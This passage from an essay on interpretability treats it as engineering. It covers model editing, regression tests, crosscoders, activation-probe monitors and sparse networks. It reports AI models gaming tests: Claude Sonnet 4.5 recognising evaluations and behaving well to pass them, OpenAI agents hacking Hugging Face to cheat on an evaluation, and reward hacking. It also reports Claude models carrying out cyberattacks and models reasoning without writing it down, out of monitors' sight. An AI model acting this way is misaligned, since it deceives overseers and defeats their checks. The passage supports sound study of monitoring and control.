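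‖(W + Δ)k − m‖² + λ Σ ‖Δkⱼ‖²

Here W is the original matrix and k is its input vector, usually taken at the last token of the subject's name. The vector m is the output that would lead the model to the new answer. The vectors kⱼ belong to facts that should stay the same, and λ sets how strongly to protect them.

The formula shows how an edit can affect other facts. Suppose k is (1, 0) for one person and (0.6, 0.8) for another. Without the second term, the smallest edit that corrects the first person's output also adds 60% of that change to the second person's output. The second term can prevent this for a limited number of facts. But once there are as many linearly independent protected vectors as each vector has entries, every edit changes the output for at least one of them. Correcting one customer's record in a database doesn't cause this problem, because the database stores each record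 separately.

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested weight editing on mistakes that a model had actually made. For each of 12,715 questions that Llama-2-7b-chat answered wrongly, they edited the right answer into a fresh copy of the model and asked the question again. Six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in the style of test used earlier. ROME succeeded 58.5% of the time and GRACE 1.2%.

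The earlier tests helped the models a lot by supplying the correct answer's tokens during generation and ignoring anything a model wrote beyond the length of the correct answer. When Yang and colleagues let an edited Llama-3-8B finish its own answers, ROME's success rate fell from 95.4% to 47.8%. Edited models often gave the right answer and then continued with repetition or false statements. One gave Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the winner of the first Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating his name.

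A single edit did little damage elsewhere, but a developer maintaining a model has to make many edits to the same copy. After 1,000 edits, ROME's success rate was 0.1% on each of three models. The average score for preserving unrelated answers was 21.3% across all the methods, but only about 4% without GRACE, which scored 100% because it stores its edits in a separate module. That module is something like the boundary that protects the rest of a program, but GRACE corrected only about 2% of the errors.

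The edits may also be cruder than they look. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that edited models tended to give the new answer even when the question contained "not". If an edit changes someone's native language to English, the model may complete both "native language is" and "native language is not" with "English". Such an edit links a name to a word without changing what the model represents about the person. It is like programming a shop's website to display a fixed price whenever a page mentions a certain product.

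### Regression tests without a specification

Researchers usually measure the damage from an edit by asking the model unrelated questions and comparing its answers with a dataset. Liu and colleagues checked this procedure on an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 2,000 questions. The model's answers agreed with the dataset on only about 33% of them. Even on those, its answer matched the dataset's exact wording just 0.5% of the time, because it might write "MIT" where the dataset had the full name. On the questions where the model disagreed with the dataset, it still got 37.6% of the answer tokens right when the test supplied the preceding ones, since some tokens are easy to guess without the question, such as "Institute" after "Massachusetts".

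Another common test checks only whether the right answer is still more probable than the wrong one, so it can miss large changes. Suppose an edit gives someone else a new employer. Before the edit, the model gives a 60% probability to Mike's real employer and 10% to that new employer. After the edit, the probabilities are 35% and 30%. The test counts Mike's job as preserved, although the model is now close to giving the wrong employer.

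Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model with its own earlier version instead. One such measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p log(p / q)

Here p is the probability of each possible next token before the edit and q is its probability afterwards. The result is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. In effect, the old model serves as the specification for everything the developer didn't mean to change. When nobody fully understands a piece of old code, programmers similarly record its current outputs and treat any later difference as suspicious. The method preserves old mistakes along with correct answers, but it doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what every answer should be.

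*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes checks that come close to a regression suite. The researchers test other contexts that call for the same words, measure KL divergence on random text, and run general benchmarks. They also apply 100 edits in three different orders, retesting earlier edits as they go. Repeated testing matters because accumulated edits have made models forget earlier edits and perform worse at reasoning and question answering, as *KLOD* (2026) recounts.

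Engineers can undo steering by turning it off, but they still need regression tests. Transluce improved Llama's answers about decimals by switching off the Bible-verse neurons, but an engineer would want to check how well Llama still answers questions about the Bible before calling that a repair.

Retraining on all the corrections together is often better than making a long series of edits. Fine-tuning had a poor reputation as an editing method, which *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) attributes to unsuitable implementations. When the researchers trained on small batches drawn from the whole set of corrections, as in ordinary training, fine-tuning became competitive with specialised methods.

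### Goodfire's repair for hallucinations

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that looking inside a model can lead to a useful repair. The Goodfire researchers wanted Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims in long answers. Checking every claim with a large model and a web search is expensive, so they trained probes to predict the results of those checks from Gemma's activations.

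1. Gemma answered questions on subjects such as law, biology and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the factual claims and searched the web to check them.
2. The researchers trained one probe to find claims in Gemma's text and another to estimate whether each claim was false.
3. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep it, retract it or correct it, and write a suitable passage.
4. Two more probes estimated whether each retraction or correction had dealt with the problem. Their scores, multiplied by ratings for readability and relevance, became the reward for reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely.

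A model trained against a probe may learn to raise its score without improving. The reward probes made this harder by reading the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new model's text. The new model could still have learned to write text that the probes scored too highly, but it couldn't raise its score by changing its own activations.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the retrained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 13 came from retractions and corrections that resolved false claims. The remaining 35 came from inserting these retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which led to fewer false claims in the rest of the text. Most of the benefit therefore disappears if the probes aren't running when people use the model.

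Without retraining, the original Gemma achieved a reduction of roughly 30% with the same monitoring and inserted passages. Retraining helped, but much of the gain didn't need it. The full result also relied on using the probes to choose among 32 candidate passages generated for each flagged claim. In a separate test with 256 candidates, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than choices based on Gemma's own written grades. This comparison favours the probes because they were trained on Gemini's verdicts, while Gemma was only asked for a score.

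The probes' clearest advantage was cost. Their rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, while rewards from Gemini with web search would have cost an estimated $344,064. Prasad and colleagues didn't train a model with the Gemini rewards, so the comparison doesn't show which reward would have produced the better model.

They checked for side effects more thoroughly than many editing studies do. The retrained model made about 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so the drop in errors didn't come from making fewer claims. Gemini picked the retrained model's answers in 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons. Scores moved by a point or less on most of the ten benchmarks, and the largest fall was from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But the original Gemma scored only 23.3% on a mathematics benchmark in the same test setup, far below its published 83.8%,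 so the setup might not have detected a loss of mathematical ability.

The system's monitor caught only 56% of hallucinations, and the model handled 42% of those badly. In rare cases, repeated or severe interventions made the text break down. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, using the same prompts and tools, so any consistent mistake in its judgements could have made the repair look better than it was. The researchers audited some results by hand to reduce this risk.

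For this repair, the team used Gemma's activations to build a low-compute test for false claims, then trained the model to do better on that test. They didn't identify a faulty neuron or explain why Gemma hallucinates. The result supports internal inspection as a way to measure faults, but it isn't evidence that engineers can trace a fault to its source and correct it there.

### Checking the training data instead

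Some faults can be fixed without looking inside the model. In *EIS II*, part of a series on interpretability for engineers, Stephen Casper tells a parable based on a real case from 2015, when Google's image software labelled Black people as gorillas. Alice, an interpretability expert, finds neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces, and supports her explanation with five types of evidence. Another researcher edits the model based on her findings, and it starts to classify many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contain very few images of Black people. He suggests adding more of these images and retraining the model, which mostly fixes the problem without side effects.

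Casper chose how both attempts turned out, so the parable isn't evidence that editing usually fails or that better data usually work. According to a reader's comment on the essay, Google's own solution, as of 2018, was to stop its software from labelling anything as a gorilla. That resembles the fix of the programmer who corrects a price on the page but leaves the mistake in the database.

The parable does show that an internal repair should be judged against what someone could achieve by examining the data for an afternoon, not just against the unedited model. Engineers already work the way Bob does. Kästner describes a system at Apple in which developers define a slice of the inputs, such as questions about nutrition, measure accuracy on it separately, and often improve that accuracy by adding labelled examples.

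Bob's method works when a fault comes from a visible gap in the data and someone thinks to look for it. It is harder to apply to hallucinations, which occur across many subjects and don't come from a single missing category of examples. Internal tools may be more useful for such faults, or when an auditor can't see the training data.

### Comparing two versions of a model

When a new release breaks something, programmers often begin with a diff, a list of the lines that changed. There might be only 40 lines to read. Subtracting one model's weights from another's gives an equally exact list, but it can contain billions of small differences with no indication of what they do.

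A crosscoder compares activations instead. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in 2024 as a variant of the sparse autoencoder. It reads the activations of two models on the same text and uses one shared set of feature strengths to reconstruct both:

ĥ_base = Σ fⱼ dⱼ_base + b_base

ĥ_chat = Σ fⱼ dⱼ_chat + b_chat

The base model is the one before fine-tuning, and the chat model is the version fine-tuned to hold conversations. Feature j has strength fⱼ, and each model has its own direction dⱼ for that feature and its own constant b. If a feature's direction has length 2 in the chat model and 0 in the base model, the feature contributes only to the chat model. Researchers call such a feature "chat-only" and take it to be something fine-tuning added.

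Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many such differences were false. The original training method, known as L1, penalised each feature by its strength multiplied by the combined length of its two directions:

penalty = fⱼ (‖dⱼ_base‖ + ‖dⱼ_chat‖)

This penalty can erase a feature that is weak in one model. In a simplified case with a strength of 1, the crosscoder minimises the squared error plus 0.6 times the length. If the true length is 2 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, the best choices are 1.7 and 0 respectively. The feature then looks chat-only although both models have it.

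The penalty can also be the same for one shared feature as for two separate copies. A shared feature with a length of 1 in each model adds as much to the penalty as a base-only feature and a chat-only feature, each with a length of 1, add together. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly model-specific features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

They trained a crosscoder with this penalty on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and it identified 3,176 features as chat-only. They then measured how much each one could help reconstruct the base model's activations. A truly chat-only feature shouldn't help much, but most of these did. A code diff with this error would list thousands of lines as new when most of them were already in the old version.

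A different training rule, BatchTopK, largely solved the problem. It keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across each batch of text instead of penalising length. Most of the chat-only features found this way were genuine, including ones for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several reasons for refusing a request.

To test whether the features mattered, the team added features from the chat model to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence from the real chat model's predictions. Over the first nine tokens they measured in a reply, the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top-ranked BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. With the original penalty, the same ranking didn't pick out the features that mattered.

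Even the improved crosscoder misses much of what fine-tuning changed. Over whole replies, the part of the chat model's activations that it failed to reconstruct accounted for slightly more of the difference in behaviour than its features did. It also can't show whether fine-tuning created a feature or made an existing one active in new situations. The main experiments covered only the middle layer of a small model, though Llama 3 models gave similar results.

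An engineer can trust a code diff to be complete, so a fault introduced by a release must involve something in the diff, even if it also depends on older code. A crosscoder's list of changed features may omit the relevant change, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing found that the features that change most aren't necessarily the ones that cause the bad answers. The list can still give the engineer a few thousand candidates with readable descriptions, which is more useful than a list of billions of changed weights. The engineer then has to suppress or restore the likely candidates and rerun the tests.

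## Dashboards and alarms for models in use

Software teams track a running system's metrics on dashboards and set alerts that go off when something goes wrong. The nearest equivalent for a neural network's internals is an alarm built on a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's activations. Google has deployed such probes in Gemini to detect users seeking help with cyberattacks.

### From labelled examples to an alarm

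Suppose the shop wants to know when someone tries to use its chat assistant for card fraud.

1. The team collects a few thousand conversations and labels each one as fraud or not fraud.
2. It runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer, for instance the average residual stream vector over all the tokens.
3. It fits a linear classifier to these vectors, so that the fraud conversations get high scores and the others get low ones.
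4. It chooses a threshold for the alarm, using conversations that it left out of step 3.
5. It tests the alarm on traffic unlike the training examples, such as much longer conversations.

The classifier is a single line of arithmetic:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the activation vector, and fitting determines the weights w and the constant b. A real h has thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If w is (2, −1), b is −1 and h is (1.5, 0.5), the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. That score would set off an alarm with a threshold of 1 but not one with a threshold of 2.

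The shop's dashboard might plot this score next to its error rate. The error rate is the share of requests that fail, and a line of code defines failure, for instance as getting no reply from the card service. New customers can change the rate but not the definition, and if a programmer changes the definition, the edit will show up in a diff. What the probe's score measures, by contrast, depends on the examples from step 1. If the people in the fraud examples also happened to be rude, the probe may have learned to detect rudeness, and nobody could tell by reading w.

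McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tried to avoid this when building a probe for conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. When they asked GPT-4o for training examples, it used particular words to signal high or low stakes, so they had it invent situations first and then write messages about each one in different tones, lengths and languages. They also discarded examples that a simple word-based classifier could sort too easily.

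The probe still made mistakes because of single words. It flagged a message asking whether it was very wrong to collect a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". The probe could also miss a harmful request surrounded by harmless text, as when a user asked for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for ways to harass people in the street.

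The probe, which read layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, worked fairly well on average when tested on six collections of text unlike its training data. It scored a random high-stakes example higher than a random low-stakes one more than 91% of the time. But with the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of low-stakes examples, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language model used as a monitor caught 55%.

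The probe's great advantage is that it needed about a millionth of the computation of language models that performed about as well. It needed so little because the monitored model had already computed the activations. That figure leaves out the overhead of copying activations off the GPU, which Yu and colleagues measured, but a probe that runs on the GPU only has to send out its score.

Retraining the probe on as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where it would be used improved it significantly, and with more examples it overtook the best language model. For all of these results, GPT-4o labelled both the training data and the test data, so the probe may have learned what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes, although the researchers' own labels for a sample mostly agreed with GPT-4o's.

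### When the traffic or the model changes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind prepared probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in real traffic to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on very long ones. In the harmful long prompts, the request came before, after or among whole repositories of ordinary code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

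The simplest probe, which averages its score over all the tokens, missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts because a short harmful request barely changes the average. For example, if the 100 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each and the other 899,900 tokens score −1 each, the average is about −0.999, compared with −1 without the request.

Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but creates another. If one harmless token in a million happens to score above the threshold, a prompt of 900,000 harmless tokens has a 59% chance of setting off the alarm. The results show both kinds of failure:

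| Monitor | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 20-head probe, highest scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Selected probe, best ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
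| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected applies this weighting within a sliding window of ten tokens and reports the highest result from any window. It handled long prompts about as well as a language model did, although its training included no long examples. An ordinary attention probe also handled long prompts after training on them, but that training took 22 times as much compute.

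The first four monitors perform much alike on short prompts, but on long prompts one misses nearly every attack and another raises false alarms on most harmless prompts. An engineer who had tested them only on short prompts would have found neither problem. The shop's error rate, by contrast, still counts failures when requests get longer.

Other changes in the traffic remained a problem for the selected probe. It missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns, compared with 14% for Flash. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as part of a story, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. The probe did better than Flash on a set of known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training. However, Kramár and colleagues say their methods offer little protection against attackers who adapt to the defence.

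A new version of the model can also change what a probe measures, even if the traffic stays the same. The probe's weights w were fitted to one network's activations. After retraining, the same conversation produces different activations, and w may no longer point in a useful direction. If the fraud score on the shop's dashboard rises after an update, there may be more fraud, or the probe may have stopped working. To find out, the team can run its labelled conversations through the new version and check whether the probe still separates them. If it doesn't, the team can fit a new one. The labelled examples are worth keeping, since they define what the probe is supposed to detect.

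This matters most for measures that developers want to follow over months. Anthropic's persona vectors, from 2025, can serve as such measures. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a description of a personality trait in ordinary language and automatically collects activations with and without the trait. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

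v = mean(h with trait) − mean(h without trait)

Suppose a model's activations average (3, 1) for flattering answers and (1, 1) for others. The difference between these averages, v, is (2, 0). Developers can add or subtract v to steer the model, or measure how far new activations lie along it. An answer with activations (2.5, 4) lies three-quarters of the way along v from the ordinary average to the flattering one. A team could plot the average of these measurements for each release and, if it rose sharply, look for flattery before users complained.

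To compare releases fairly, the team would have to recompute v and both averages for each one. Even then, a rise shows only that the activations look more like those of the flattering examples, so someone would still have to read some of the answers.

### A hundred harmful conversations in a million

Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. A probe catches 90% of the harmful ones and raises false alarms on 1% of the rest. It flags 90 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones. Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, although the probe classifies about 99% of all conversations correctly.

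Few teams could have people read 10,000 conversations to find 90 harmful ones. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would reduce false alarms to about 100, but the probe would catch far fewer harmful conversations. Software alerts have the same problem when the fault is rare and the signal is noisy. The problem is worse for probes because their signal is a statistical guess, whereas a failed payment is usually a definite event.

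Adding a second stage reduces false alarms. The probe checks all the traffic, and a language model then reads the roughly 1% that the probe flags. If the language model also catches 90% of the harmful conversations it reads and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, 81 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, which people could read in a day or two.

This calculation assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. In practice, the harmless conversations that fool the probe are likely to be difficult ones, such as a security engineer's questions about a past attack. Kramár and colleagues collected short prompts of that kind, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14% of them, compared with 0.3% of ordinary prompts. If the second monitor did as badly on everything the probe passed to it, the result would be much less impressive:

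| Design | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two stages with unrelated mistakes | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Two stages, with 14% false alarms in the second | 81 | 1,400 | 5% |

The second stage also misses some of the harmful conversations that the first caught. Kramár and colleagues limit this loss by using two thresholds. They keep the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and use the language model to classify the cases in between. Passing 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, and some versions beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. However, the error bars are wide, and those of most designs overlap.

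To choose thresholds, the researchers gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks. Even with this weighting, one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms if only one conversation in 10,000 is an attack. Whether that is sensible depends on what an alarm does, since a false alarm matters much less if it sends a conversation to a second monitor than if it blocks a customer's account.

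McKenzie and colleagues also tested two stages, with a different rule for what to pass on. They sent the language model the conversations with probe scores closest to the median, treating those as the most uncertain. For one of their monitors, sending 40% of the conversations worked as well as sending all of them. However, half of the examples in their tests were high-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary between the two groups. When only one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the conversations near the median are nearly all harmless, and the uncertain ones have scores near the top. A team that used this rule for rare events would spend most of its money on conversations that didn't need a second check.

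Anthropic has found a way to use a language model as a monitor with less computation. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the system appends a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, and Claude assesses whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and why. The system reuses the stored results from processing the conversation, so the only extra computation is for the instruction and a few tokens of output.

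With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with false alarms on 1% of the others. On a million conversations, that would mean about 10,000 false alarms, though reviewers can use the priority ratings to decide where to start. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't account for harmful conversations that both missed. Zhang and colleagues consider it an advantage that the assessments improve with the models. But this also means the monitor changes with every new model, so the number of flags can change after a release even if users behave as before.

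### Failures that nobody listed

All these alarms count as monitoring under the definitions in *Observability Engineering*, because somebody has to think of card fraud or cyberattacks before anyone can label examples of them. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the concepts in advance can leave blind spots.

After Claude models carried out cyberattacks on real systems, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise with a configuration error that leaves no permitted way to solve it. Software teams likewise add an alert after an outage, and it will probably catch the next outage of that kind. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a probe for another known problem, reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating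 instead of doing the task. Goodfire published it two months after OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face to find out how to cheat on an evaluation.

Probes do let a team investigate new questions about past behavior, as an observable software system does. If the team has kept the model's conversations and weights, it can train a probe for a newly discovered problem and run it over last month's traffic, without waiting for the problem to happen again. But the team must know which problem it is looking for before it can train the probe.

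Engineers who don't yet know what to ask need tools that can reveal concepts nobody specified. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders. In a recorded talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected explanations for a model's behaviour, but that linear probes and steering vectors work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. This is close to the distinction between observability and monitoring, although Nanda doesn't use those words.

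Natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, also don't need a list of concepts, so they can help find problems that nobody would have trained a probe for in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes their use in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent papers, the audit traced the model's tendency to suddenly answer in Russian to malformed training data.

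On 10 of 16 evaluations in the same audit, the texts showed signs in more than 5% of cases that the model recognised a test. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned this in its output. The signs became stronger or weaker as expected when the researchers steered the model's awareness or made the tests more realistic, which is good evidence that the signs reflected something real.

A tool can be very useful in an audit and still make a poor alarm. This one reported awareness of a test in about 4% of the ordinary conversations used as a control. An auditor who compares averages over whole evaluations can subtract that background rate. But an alarm has to work on one conversation at a time, and a 4% rate would produce 40,000 flags per million conversations. Anthropic's summary put the rate in real conversations below 1%, but even 1% would produce 10,000.

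Anthropic's current assessment fits these results. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote on 3 December that Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that turn activations into text, but that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that could be useful within 18 months.

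One reason for the hurry is that other kinds of monitoring may be getting weaker. Developers can often see what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less revealing than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, monitors that read activations will matter more, whether or not they are ready. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

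### Judging tools by what people can do with them

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should judge interpretability tools by whether they help with a practical task. Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model never misbehaved. They explain that Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers built a vector from the difference between the model's activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this vector during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The method was very simple and needed no detailed account of how the model worked.

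Nanda contrasts this with the team's work on sparse autoencoders. For about six months, the team tried to improve how accurately a small number of features could reconstruct activations. The scores improved, but nobody knew how low the error had to be before the tool became useful. The team learned more when it tested the tool on specific tasks. For example, the team had predicted that a classifier built on a sparse autoencoder's features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this turned out to be mostly false.

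Nanda calls such tests proxy tasks, because they stand in for a larger goal that researchers can't yet test directly. Success on a good proxy task would convince a sceptical researcher that the larger goal had come closer. Nanda still allows researchers to explore out of curiosity, but recommends stopping after about two weeks to look for a task that could show whether the finding is true and useful. The Gemini study, which Nanda co-wrote, shows the value of this approach. Its researchers counted missed attacks on realistic traffic and so discovered that the simplest probe was useless on long prompts.

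Some critics think the approach gives up too much. One reader of the post replied that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, and that researchers who require practical results within ten years will miss discoveries of that size. Yogesh objects in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that a tool for translating activations into text can hallucinate the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. That warning is fair, but it is a reason to test such tools on tasks with known answers, as Nanda recommends.

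*Balancing Rigor and Utility* raises a harder problem for Nanda, which is how a researcher would notice that a proxy task no longer tracks its goal. In the Sonnet case, Anthropic's alignment tests were a proxy for good behaviour in real use, and they stopped working when the model learned to recognise them. The researchers became suspicious because a rate of exactly zero was implausibly good. A fall from 8% to 5% would have looked like ordinary progress on a dashboard.

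## Networks built so that their parts have known meanings

Every method described so far looks for meanings in a finished network. If the problem is that nobody gave the parts names, boundaries and purposes, developers could try supplying them in advance. Some researchers have done this by compiling a human-written program into a transformer's weights. Others let training find the weights but add constraints so that the parts are simpler or have assigned jobs.

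### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs in the language RASP into transformers. RASP has two main kinds of operation. One changes the value at each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does. The other selects positions and averages their values, as an attention head does.

One example program calculates, at each position, what share of the tokens so far are "x". Its first variable is 1 where the token is "x" and 0 elsewhere, and its second is the average of the first up to that point. For the text "xacx", the first variable is 1, 0, 0, 1 and the second is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiler then does the following:

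1. It draws a graph of the program's operations and works out which values each variable can take.
2. It translates each operation into an attention or feed-forward block, and orders the blocks so that each runs after the ones it depends on.
3. It reserves separate directions in the residual stream for each variable, then writes the weight matrices.

The resulting transformer has 14 numbers per token in its residual stream. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold the two variables. The transformer has four blocks, but the first and last do nothing.

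Researchers have the source code for these networks, which they don't have for trained ones. If an attribution tool traces an answer to the first block, or a labelling tool describes the first variable as "vowels", they can see that the tool is wrong. Lindner and colleagues suggest scoring probes, attribution methods and causal tracing this way, but leave those tests to later work. They instead tested a theory by compressing compiled transformers into fewer dimensions. They found that the compressed versions dropped variables the task didn't need and stored less important ones in superposition, meaning that the variables shared directions.

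A high score on a compiled network would be weak evidence that a tool works on Llama. The compiler gives every variable its own direction, so the network lacks the overlap between variables that makes trained networks hard to read. It also leaves out the normalisation steps that real language models use. A low score would be more informative, since a tool that fails when the variables are separate is unlikely to do better when they overlap. Compressing the network first, as Lindner and colleagues did, makes the test harder and more realistic.

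The approach can't replace training, because it only works when somebody already knows the algorithm. People can write RASP programs that sort numbers or check brackets, but nobody knows how to write one that summarises a contract.

### Training with most weights at zero

An ordinary neuron is hard to trace partly because it has thousands of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers whose neurons have very few. After each training step on Python code, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until the sparsest models had only about one nonzero weight in 1,000.

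They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it while every neuron and channel outside the circuit was held at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense transformer with the same overall prediction error. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on its task.

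The circuit for closing a string has only nine connections, and an engineer could read it almost like code. In an early feed-forward layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, two open brackets give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. After 40 tokens, they give only 0.05, so the model should wrongly close just one. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit, and the complete model did fail on long lists, as did dense models of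 similar ability. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible label, because the explanation revealed a fault on inputs outside the original task.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser simplifies its circuits but worsens its predictions. Larger models have both simpler circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues couldn't keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists that limit a year later. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones.

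Sparsity limits how many connections a part can have, but people still have to work out what the part does. Gao and colleagues picked three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day interpreting each by hand. Some of the parts had the same meaning throughout the training data, but others didn't, and in harder tasks concepts were still spread across several neurons that also had other functions. So a label that is correct for one task may leave out what the part does elsewhere.

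*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a later study, reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in dense models. This is encouraging for the idea of reading a network line by line, like source code, though the study covers small models.

To avoid this inefficiency, Gao and colleagues also tried training a sparse model as a companion to an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between them. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a string with the wrong mark. A similar experiment on line endings had a weaker effect. As with attribution graphs, an engineer who relied on the companion would be studying a substitute and would have to test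 each explanation on the original model.

### Sending chosen data to chosen weights

Gradient routing assigns purposes to parts of a network without trying to make their insides readable. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, run each text through the network normally, but control which weights learn from it. In its simplest form, the update to a weight w is:

w ← w − η × m × ∂L/∂w

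Here L is the prediction error, η sets the step size, and m is a mask that the developer chooses for that text. To put knowledge of viruses in 80 particular neurons, a developer would set m to 1 for those neurons' weights and 0 for the others whenever the text is about viruses.

In one experiment, the researchers reserved a single number in the residual stream and routed only the word "California" to it. After training, the number was also linked to Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento. The researchers welcome this effect, which they call absorption. Once a part is useful for California, it also helps to predict related words, which weakens the training pressure to learn about them elsewhere. Absorption helps a developer who wants to collect a whole subject in one place from incomplete labels. It is a concern for an engineer who needs an exact name for each part, because the assigned meaning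 turned out to be only partly right.

A larger test had a similar problem. The researchers routed 20 words related to virology to chosen neurons in a model with 0.7 billion parameters, then removed those neurons. Prediction error rose by about 1.7 on text about dangerous biology and by even more, about 1.9, on ordinary web text. The rest of the network evidently relied on those neurons. A short round of further training repaired most of the general damage. Even after the model was also trained on two of the biology texts, its error on that subject was 0.18 above the original, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text.

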